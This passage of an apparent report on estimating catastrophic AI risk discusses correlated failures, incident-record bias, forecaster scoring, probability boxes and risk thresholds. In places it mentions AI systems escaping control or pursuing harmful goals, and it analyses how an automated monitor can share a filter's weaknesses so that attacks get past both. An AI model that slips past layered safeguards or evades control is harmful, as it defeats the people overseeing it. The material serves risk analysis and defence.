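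The one generator that survived kept two reactors safe. It was air-cooled, so it did not rely on seawater pumps, and it stood on higher ground than most of the others. Adding more generators of the same design as those that failed, in the same basements, would not have helped.

American records would not capture such events well, because common-cause failures are counted separately for each reactor. Ma and colleagues report that analysts usually expect weaker links between equipment at neighbouring reactors than within one reactor. The Idaho laboratory plans a limited study of links between neighbouring reactors, covering diesel generators and some of the equipment that supplies cooling water.

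### Four years without an AI catastrophe

ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and nearly four years have passed without an AI-caused catastrophe. If catastrophes happened at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance of none in n years would be e^(−rn). Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln 20 / n ≈ 3 / n

After four years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months. The true rate may be thousands of times lower, but four years is too short a record to show that. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 a year would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

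Counting uses of AI instead of years does not solve the problem. Suppose people have had a trillion conversations with AI systems and none led to a catastrophe. The same formula gives an upper bound of three catastrophes per trillion conversations. But if use doubles every year, people will have about another trillion conversations next year, so the bound for that year alone is about three catastrophes, which is less informative than the bound from counting years.

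The formula also assumes that the rate stays the same. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that this horizon doubles about every four months. At that pace, it grows eightfold in a year and about 4,000-fold in four. Most of those four safe years involved much weaker systems, although the horizon isn't a measure of danger. If only the last year is relevant, the bound rises to three catastrophes a year. The NRC's latest estimates, by contrast, use failures from 15 years of operation.

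Pooling records worked for nuclear power because engineers could count failures of pumps and valves, which are far more common than meltdowns. The equivalent for AI would be records of the individual steps and safeguards in a risk chain.

### What incident records leave out

Cybercrime has the most incidents to count, but Murray and colleagues found that much of the data they wanted was not public. Attackers reveal little, and mostly about successful attacks. Victims may hide an attack to protect their reputation, or may never notice it. Sources often give widely different values for the same statistic, and data more than a year old may be out of date.

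These gaps can greatly distort a success rate. Suppose 64 of 1,000 attacks succeed, the same 6.4% rate as in the ransomware example. If half of the successes become public but only 5% of the failures do, the record contains 32 successes and 47 failures, an apparent success rate of 41%.

The distortion is worse for links between safeguards. Suppose that an attacker has to get past two safeguards, each of which independently fails in 10% of 1,000 attacks. The links that an analyst would find depend on which attacks make it into the record:

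| Attacks on record | Number | Second safeguard fails when the first fails | Second safeguard fails when the first holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| At least one safeguard failed | 190 | 10% | 100% |
| Both failed, causing harm | 10 | 100% | No cases |

In the second row, the safeguards seem to compensate for each other, because the second holds in 90% of the attacks where the first fails but in none where the first holds. In the third row, they seem to share every weakness. The safeguards are independent, so both patterns come entirely from leaving out some of the attacks.

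Records of ordinary incidents can also miss much of the expected harm. Murray and colleagues say damage per attack probably has a fat tail, meaning that rare, very costly attacks account for a large part of the average. Suppose a typical successful ransomware attack costs $0.8 million, but one in 2,000 spreads from a small supplier to its customers and costs an extra $1 billion. These rare attacks add $0.5 million to the average, or 38% of the new total. With 128 successful attacks a year, five years of complete records would still have a 73% chance of containing none of them.

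SaferAI's researchers call it essential to check their models against incident data, which they had not yet done. Even if a model matched total harm perfectly, its individual factors would remain uncertain. For example, ten crews each making 200 attempts a year with a 6.4% success rate would have 128 successes in total, as would twenty crews each making 400 attempts with a 1.6% success rate. The difference matters for forecasts because AI could raise the success rate at most 16-fold in the first case but 62-fold in the second.

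### Near misses and mandatory reports

Near misses are more common than disasters and can reveal the same links. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators cut back the emergency cooling, as operators at Three Mile Island did 18 months later. Davis-Besse was running at low power, and its crew closed off the leak before the core was damaged. Every step of the sequence except core damage was therefore on record before the Three Mile Island accident.

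Engineers can also quantify how close an event came to disaster. *Common-Cause Failure Treatment in Event Assessment* (Kelly, Shen and colleagues, 2010) describes how analysts enter the failures that happened into a plant's risk model and calculate the remaining risk.

Suppose one of the two backup pumps fails and the other works. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that the second would also have failed was 1 in 1,000. If β is 10%, it was about 1 in 10, so the same event looks 100 times more serious. Scoring a near miss therefore requires a value for β, which an AI risk model lacks.

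The analyst has to judge whether the cause of the first pump's failure could also have made the second fail. According to the NRC, an increased potential for common-cause failure often accounts for much of a deficiency's seriousness. But modelling uncertainties can lead analysts to overestimate that potential, according to another NRC report.

A collection of near misses can supply the missing number if it includes the cases where only one safeguard failed. If AI companies recorded 100 failures of one safeguard, and a second failed at the same time in 10 of them, the 95% interval for the share would run from roughly 5% to 18%. That is precise enough to be useful, and 100 failures is a realistic number. When Anthropic reviewed its own test runs, it counted all the runs it searched as well as the few that contained breaches, which provides the kind of denominator this estimate requires.

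Voluntary disclosure is unlikely to produce such a record, because reporting more failures makes a company look less safe. A legal duty to report would reduce this problem, particularly if it also covered failures that another safeguard caught. But it would not uncover attacks that nobody noticed. For example, the two victims that Anthropic reached after its accidental breaches had not noticed them.

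Regulators would also have to keep the definitions stable. If reports double after a new rule takes effect, analysts need to know whether failures became more common or companies disclosed more of them. A pooled figure would also combine different models and safeguards, as the early nuclear estimates combined pumps with strainers. Separating the data by safeguard and model generation would fix that, but could leave only a few failures in each group.

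Some dangerous combinations would still be missing from the records. An AI system that can defeat every current safeguard in the same way would be the equivalent of the tsunami, and failures of weaker systems might give no sign of it.

### Scoring the forecasters

Expert estimates will have to fill many of the remaining gaps, and records can at least help to show which experts to trust. A common test is the Brier score, which for one forecast is

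(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event that happens scores 0.01, while one who gives 50% scores 0.25.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from a 2022 contest with 169 participants. Some were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. On 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, the two groups did about equally well overall.

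This result does little to settle whether to believe AI experts' or superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe, because the two groups' short-term scores gave no reason to prefer either. In the same tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

Forecasts of AI progress have more consistently been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. On the virology test described earlier, AI matched the human team years before most participants expected. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, found that both groups expected AI to have a greater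 impact than they had nine months earlier.

If experts underestimate AI progress in general, their estimates of all the factors that depend on it will share this error, and the errors will compound. An analyst who knew the size of the bias could correct for it, but a bias in forecasts of benchmark results may not carry over to forecasts of harm. For example, someone can underestimate how quickly AI will solve hard problems and still overestimate how many criminals will use it.

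Shared error also makes track records less informative than they look. If a forecaster answers n questions and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the answers are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones when estimating the average bias. With 20 questions about AI progress and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. One surprising year for AI could make a forecaster look good or bad on nearly all of them.

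A forecaster's good scores on single factors cannot validate their estimate of the whole chain. Suppose two forecasters agree that each of two safeguards has a 10% chance of failing in an attack. The first thinks the failures are independent, and so expects both safeguards to fail in 1% of attacks. The second thinks the failures share one cause, and so expects both to fail in 10%. They will still give the same answers, and get the same scores, on every question about a single safeguard.

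To tell them apart, someone has to ask each forecaster how likely both safeguards are to fail together, and then observe enough attacks. If 30 attacks pass without a joint failure, the second forecaster is probably wrong, because that result had only a 4% chance under their forecast. If the two forecasts imply joint failure rates of 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, as with the pumps, the same test needs about 30,000 attempts. Plant operators can start pumps that many times across many reactors, but nobody will observe 30,000 attempts at an AI catastrophe.

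## How can a risk estimate be reported and used when the interactions are unknown?

Companies and governments have to make decisions about AI systems long before anyone has recorded enough joint failures to measure how those failures are linked. Suppose a regulator lets a company release a system only if the 95th percentile of the estimated yearly risk of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. An analyst multiplies six factors, each with an error factor of 3, and gets a median of 1 in 200,000, one-twentieth of the limit.

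If the errors in the six factors are independent, the product has the error factor of 15 calculated earlier. The 95th percentile is then 0.7 in 10,000, and the system passes. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 but the uncertainty about each factor is unchanged, the error factor is 154, the 95th percentile is 7.7 in 10,000, and the system fails.

A correlation of 0.05 is enough to push the error factor above 20, the point at which the system fails. Telling a correlation of 0.05 from zero usually takes about 3,000 paired observations, and nobody has even a hundred for the factors in an AI risk model. The analyst therefore can't measure the correlation well enough to tell which it is, and has to report the estimate in a way that makes this problem visible.

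### Showing the result for several correlations

The simplest solution is to repeat the calculation with different correlations and publish all the answers:

| Correlation | 95th percentile, per 10,000 years | Mean, per 10,000 years | Chance that the true rate is above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3% |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 7% |
| 0.25 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 11% |
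| 0.5 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 16% |

This table shows that the choice of rule matters as much as the correlation. A rule about the median would let the system pass in every row. A rule about the mean would let it pass up to a correlation of about 0.25, and the actual rule stops it at 0.05. The last column is probably the most useful to a decision-maker, because it gives the chance of being over the limit. Here that chance is 3% for a "pass" and 16% for a "fail", a smaller difference than the labels suggest.

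Someone still has to choose the highest correlation in the table. They can start by listing the assumptions behind each factor and counting how many factors rely on each one. If five of the six estimates rest on the same benchmark, a table whose highest correlation is 0.1 is hard to defend. An expert who estimates the total risk directly doesn't have to state a correlation, but that estimate still depends on how the expert thinks the factors are linked.

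### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

An analyst who can't defend any particular range of correlations can calculate limits that hold for every possible pattern of dependence. The Fréchet bounds are limits of this kind for the probabilities of steps, and a probability box is the equivalent for uncertain quantities.

To draw a probability box, the analyst starts with a curve that shows, for each level of risk, the chance that the true risk is at or below that level. There is only one such curve if the analyst knows how the factors depend on each other, but many are possible if that dependence is unknown. The edges of the box are the highest and lowest values these curves can reach at each level of risk.

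The upper limit for the 95th percentile takes only a little arithmetic. A product's 95th percentile can't exceed the average of its highest 5% of values. On the log scale, that average is largest when all six factors reach their own highest 5% together. For a factor with an error factor of 3, the highest 5% of values have a geometric mean of about 3.97 times the median, so for the product the limit is

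3.97⁶ ≈ 3,900 times the median.

In the example, the 95th percentile could therefore be as high as about 190 in 10,000. A similar calculation gives a lower limit of 0.65 times the median, or 0.03 in 10,000.

The upper limit is more than five times the 36 in 10,000 produced by fully correlated errors. Full correlation concentrates the most extreme values of all six factors in the same few outcomes, far above the 95th percentile. Spreading those values more evenly over the worst 5% of outcomes raises the 95th percentile.

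A range from 0.03 to 190 includes both clear passes and clear failures, so the regulator can't decide this case from the box alone. The box would be enough for some other systems. Whatever the pattern of dependence, a system would pass if its median were below 1 in 39 million and fail if it were above 1 in 6,500. Between those two medians, which differ by a factor of 6,000, the regulator needs to know something about dependence.

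Even a rough judgement about shared assumptions can greatly narrow the range of medians that the regulator can't decide on. If the regulator accepts that the average correlation is between 0 and 0.5, and that the errors follow the joint lognormal pattern used so far, any median below 1 in 1.5 million passes and any above 1 in 150,000 fails. The undecided range shrinks from a factor of 6,000 to a factor of about ten. A probability box is a useful check on how much of the answer comes from that judgement.

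### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

Another option is to report how much evidence there is as well as what it points to. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die. Suppose you have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and have to estimate the chance of rolling a star without knowing what is on the other three.

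One of the six faces definitely has a star, so the evidence in favour is 1/6, or 17%, which Lohn calls the Belief. Two faces definitely have no star, which leaves four that could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6, or 67%. Someone who must give a single probability might answer 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star. The gap between the Belief and the Plausibility comes from ignorance and narrows as you see more of the die.

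For a catastrophe, Lohn writes the same information as a triplet, [C, N, I]. C is the certainty that a catastrophe will occur, N is the certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to one, and

Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, probability = C / (C + N).

The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give a probability of 0.25. An expert with the first triplet knows everything relevant and thinks the world is random. An expert with the second knows almost nothing and has a Plausibility of 99.7%. A government might want to prepare for the catastrophe in the first case and pay for research in the second, but it can't tell the cases apart if both experts report only "25%".

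Lohn applies this to a study in which a sceptical group put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. The triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would produce those probabilities. In that case, the groups would see the same amount of evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Nobody had asked the questions that would settle whether the groups' Beliefs actually differed. Lohn thinks they probably did, because the concerned group gave weight to cases where a more intelligent species drove a less intelligent one to extinction, while the sceptics argued that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

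When ignorance is high, a small change in N can change the probability a lot. If the second expert's N drops from 0.003 to 0.001, the probability doubles from 25% to 50%, while the Plausibility hardly changes. Another common convention splits the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes. It gives 25% for the first triplet and 49.9% for the second, so whether the two experts agree depends on the convention.

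Triplets do not remove the need to know about dependence either. Suppose that one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. Lohn combines them in several ways:

| What the experts think about the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know | Either | 32% | 100% |
| They are certain there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
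| They are certain there will be no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

In the last two rows, the experts' agreement on a catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and their agreement on no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance.

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If ten experts are each 15% certain of a catastrophe and ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%. If all ten got their 15% from the same articles, the combined Belief should still be 15%. For experts who share evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average. Real experts share some of their evidence, so the analyst has to judge how much.

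The same problem appears along a risk chain. Suppose each of five steps has a Belief of 30% and a Plausibility of 70%. If the evidence for each step is independent, the whole chain has a Belief of 0.2% and a Plausibility of 17%. If one unknown fact settles all five steps, the chain's Belief and Plausibility are 30% and 70%, the same as for a single step.

Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give different and sometimes paradoxical results. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh described a famous paradox of this kind. If one expert is 99% sure that the next AI disaster will come from criminals, another is 99% sure that it will come from an AI escaping control, and both give the remaining 1% to an accident, Dempster's rule gives an accident a 100% chance of being the cause, because it is the only cause that both experts consider possible.

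Lohn also warns that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable", and that they have had less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probability. He defends the method mainly as a way to think and communicate clearly about risk, and does not claim that its numbers are more accurate. That seems right, because asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side takes almost no effort, and the answers would be useful even if nobody combined them with a formula.

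### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Some critics would prefer to keep these estimates out of policy. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a government must justify restrictions on freedom to the people it restricts, and that a forecaster's hunch is not enough to do so. They accept three ways of justifying a probability to a sceptic.

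A risk estimate can be based on a record of similar events, which insurers use to price the risk of car accidents, or on a reliable theory. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts, and physics lets them extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. Forecasters of AI risk have neither, so they rely on their own judgement and ask people to trust their track records. Narayanan and Kapoor think track records can't help with rare events.

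In their example, two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. Showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take about 100 million forecasts with a logarithmic scoring rule, or about a trillion with the Brier score.

Under the logarithmic rule, however, a forecaster who calls an event impossible receives an infinite penalty if it happens even once. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore suspect that forecasters with a wide range of possible answers tend to report the high end. They also think that people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters.

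These biases would make estimates too high, whereas wrongly assuming that unlikely steps are independent makes them too low. Nobody knows which error is larger. This is a reason to consider published probabilities unreliable, but not to treat them as upper limits.

Narayanan and Kapoor see a role for forecasts of AI milestones, such as economic effects, because people can check them. For catastrophic risk, they want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that such policies should also help if the risk is high, and asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be so unsure about the risk yet confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

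*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, does not attempt to put probabilities on its predictions. It classes catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own, as a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. By contrast, it considers further research unlikely to resolve the uncertainty about nuclear war.

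In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project rejects this distinction because forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold in their estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI is the harder case but calls this a difference of degree. It argues that being very unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to act as if it is safe, and compares the dismissal of speculative risks to early March 2020, when some commentators thought the prospect of a Covid pandemic relied on too many unproven assumptions to worry about.

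Kapoor and Narayanan's later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues for resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks from any source. They suggest rewards for people who report software flaws, security testing for hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic biological material. Many of these measures would also reduce ordinary crime and accidents, so a government could justify them without an estimate of catastrophic risk.

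More specialised measures are harder to justify this way. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and a programme costing $1 billion a year would halve the risk but do no other good. In the six-factor example, the programme would prevent about $95 million of harm a year on average if the errors are independent, and about $2.7 billion if their correlation is 0.5. The government has to decide whether to fund the programme even if it refuses to estimate the risk.

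### Which conclusions survive unknown dependence?

People who defend explicit numbers usually claim that they are useful, rather than that they are accurate. They say that numbers expose disagreements, help rank safety measures, and sometimes settle a decision because every reasonable estimate falls on the same side of a limit. Each claim is stronger in some cases than in others.

Two analysts can report the same headline figure and still disagree, which readers can see only if the analysts also publish their medians and the correlations they assume. Suppose both report a 95th percentile of 7.7 in 10,000, but one has a median of 1 in 200,000 and assumes a correlation of 0.5, while the other has a median of 1 in 19,000 and assumes independence. The first should look for assumptions that several estimates share, and the second should check the estimates themselves.

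Analysts can often rank safety measures more reliably than they can estimate the total risk. If police can halve the number of attackers in every scenario, the risk halves whatever the correlation between the factors, and so do its median, mean and 95th percentile. This measure therefore reduces the risk more than one that cuts the harm per attack by a third in every scenario. Analysts can reach this conclusion without knowing whether the risk is 1 in 200,000 or 1 in 2,000.

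Safeguards that back one another up are the main exception. Suppose a company's filter misses 10% of attacks, and the company can add either an automatic monitor that misses 5% or a human review that misses 30%.

| | Attacks that get past both, if failures are independent | If the monitor fails only where the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and monitor | 0.5% | 5% |
| Filter and human review | 3% | 3% |

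The monitor is six times better than the review in the first column and worse in the second. The ranking changes when the monitor misses more than 30% of the attacks that got past the filter. The company could test this without estimating the total risk by collecting 20 attacks that beat the filter and running them against the monitor. The monitor should miss about one if its failures are independent of the filter's, and about ten if it shares the filter's weakness completely. The human review needs the same test, since reviewers might trust the filter too much.

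Numbers can settle a decision, but only if the range covers dependence as well as the individual factors. In the example, the 90% interval runs from 0.003 to 0.7 in 10,000 if the errors are independent. A company could publish that interval and say, accurately, that all of it is below the limit. But a correlation of 0.05 between the errors would be enough to push the top of the interval over the limit.

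### Risk limits in current practice

Other industries have used numerical risk limits for decades, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give several examples in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Under American aviation rules, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

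Industries and countries agree much less about large accidents. The yearly risk they consider acceptable for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. That 100,000-fold difference is far larger than the tenfold difference that the correlation made to the 95th percentile. Governments would still argue about the limit even if they had a perfect risk estimate.

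Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates for AI are too unreliable to be the sole basis for deciding whether a company may release a system. They recommend that companies set a risk limit, use a risk model to find the capabilities at which an AI system would exceed it, and base most decisions on those capabilities. It is much easier to test whether a system can carry out a cyberattack than to estimate how many people will use it for one.

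This is a reasonable division of labour, but the correlation still affects where the company sets the capability threshold. In the six-factor example, suppose the company wants to know how much further AI could raise the risk before it reaches 1 in 10,000. The answer is 20-fold using the median, but using the 95th percentile it is 1.4-fold if the errors are independent, and no increase is possible if their correlation is 0.5. Once the company has turned one of these answers into a test score, outsiders can't see which assumption it made.

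Few companies seem to have produced a numerical risk estimate. Jackson and colleagues reviewed developers' cyber thresholds in January 2026 and found that many rely only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with weak links to evidence. Companies mostly use verbal grades, and the same word can mean different things at different companies. In its framework, OpenAI reserves "Critical" for models that can, for example, find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Amazon sets a lower bar in its framework, using "Critical" for a model that helps a moderately skilled person discover valuable flaws and automate attacks on them.

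Google's framework comes closer to setting a risk limit, since it refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". But it gives no figure, and expected harm, as a mean, depends heavily on the correlation.

Regulation is moving towards explicit risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires risk management for the most powerful general-purpose models to consider both the severity and the probability of risks. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for these models asks companies that sign it to model and estimate such risks.

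Koessler and colleagues warn that requiring an estimate gives companies a reason to produce a low one. Assuming independence is an easy way to do so, because it is conventional and looks neutral. They suggest that regulators could have separate assessors judge each stage of an attack, so that nobody can steer the total. This would also limit the effect of one person's mistaken assumption to a single stage. But each assessor would have to know what success at the earlier stages implies, and someone would still need to review the links between stages, because no assessor would be responsible for noticing a condition that affects all of them.

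Koessler and colleagues also propose that crossing a risk limit could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, rather than trigger an automatic ban. That would suit the system with the median of 1 in 200,000, because whether it passes depends on a correlation too small to measure. Before deciding on the release, the regulator could ask the company to show which assumptions its six estimates share.
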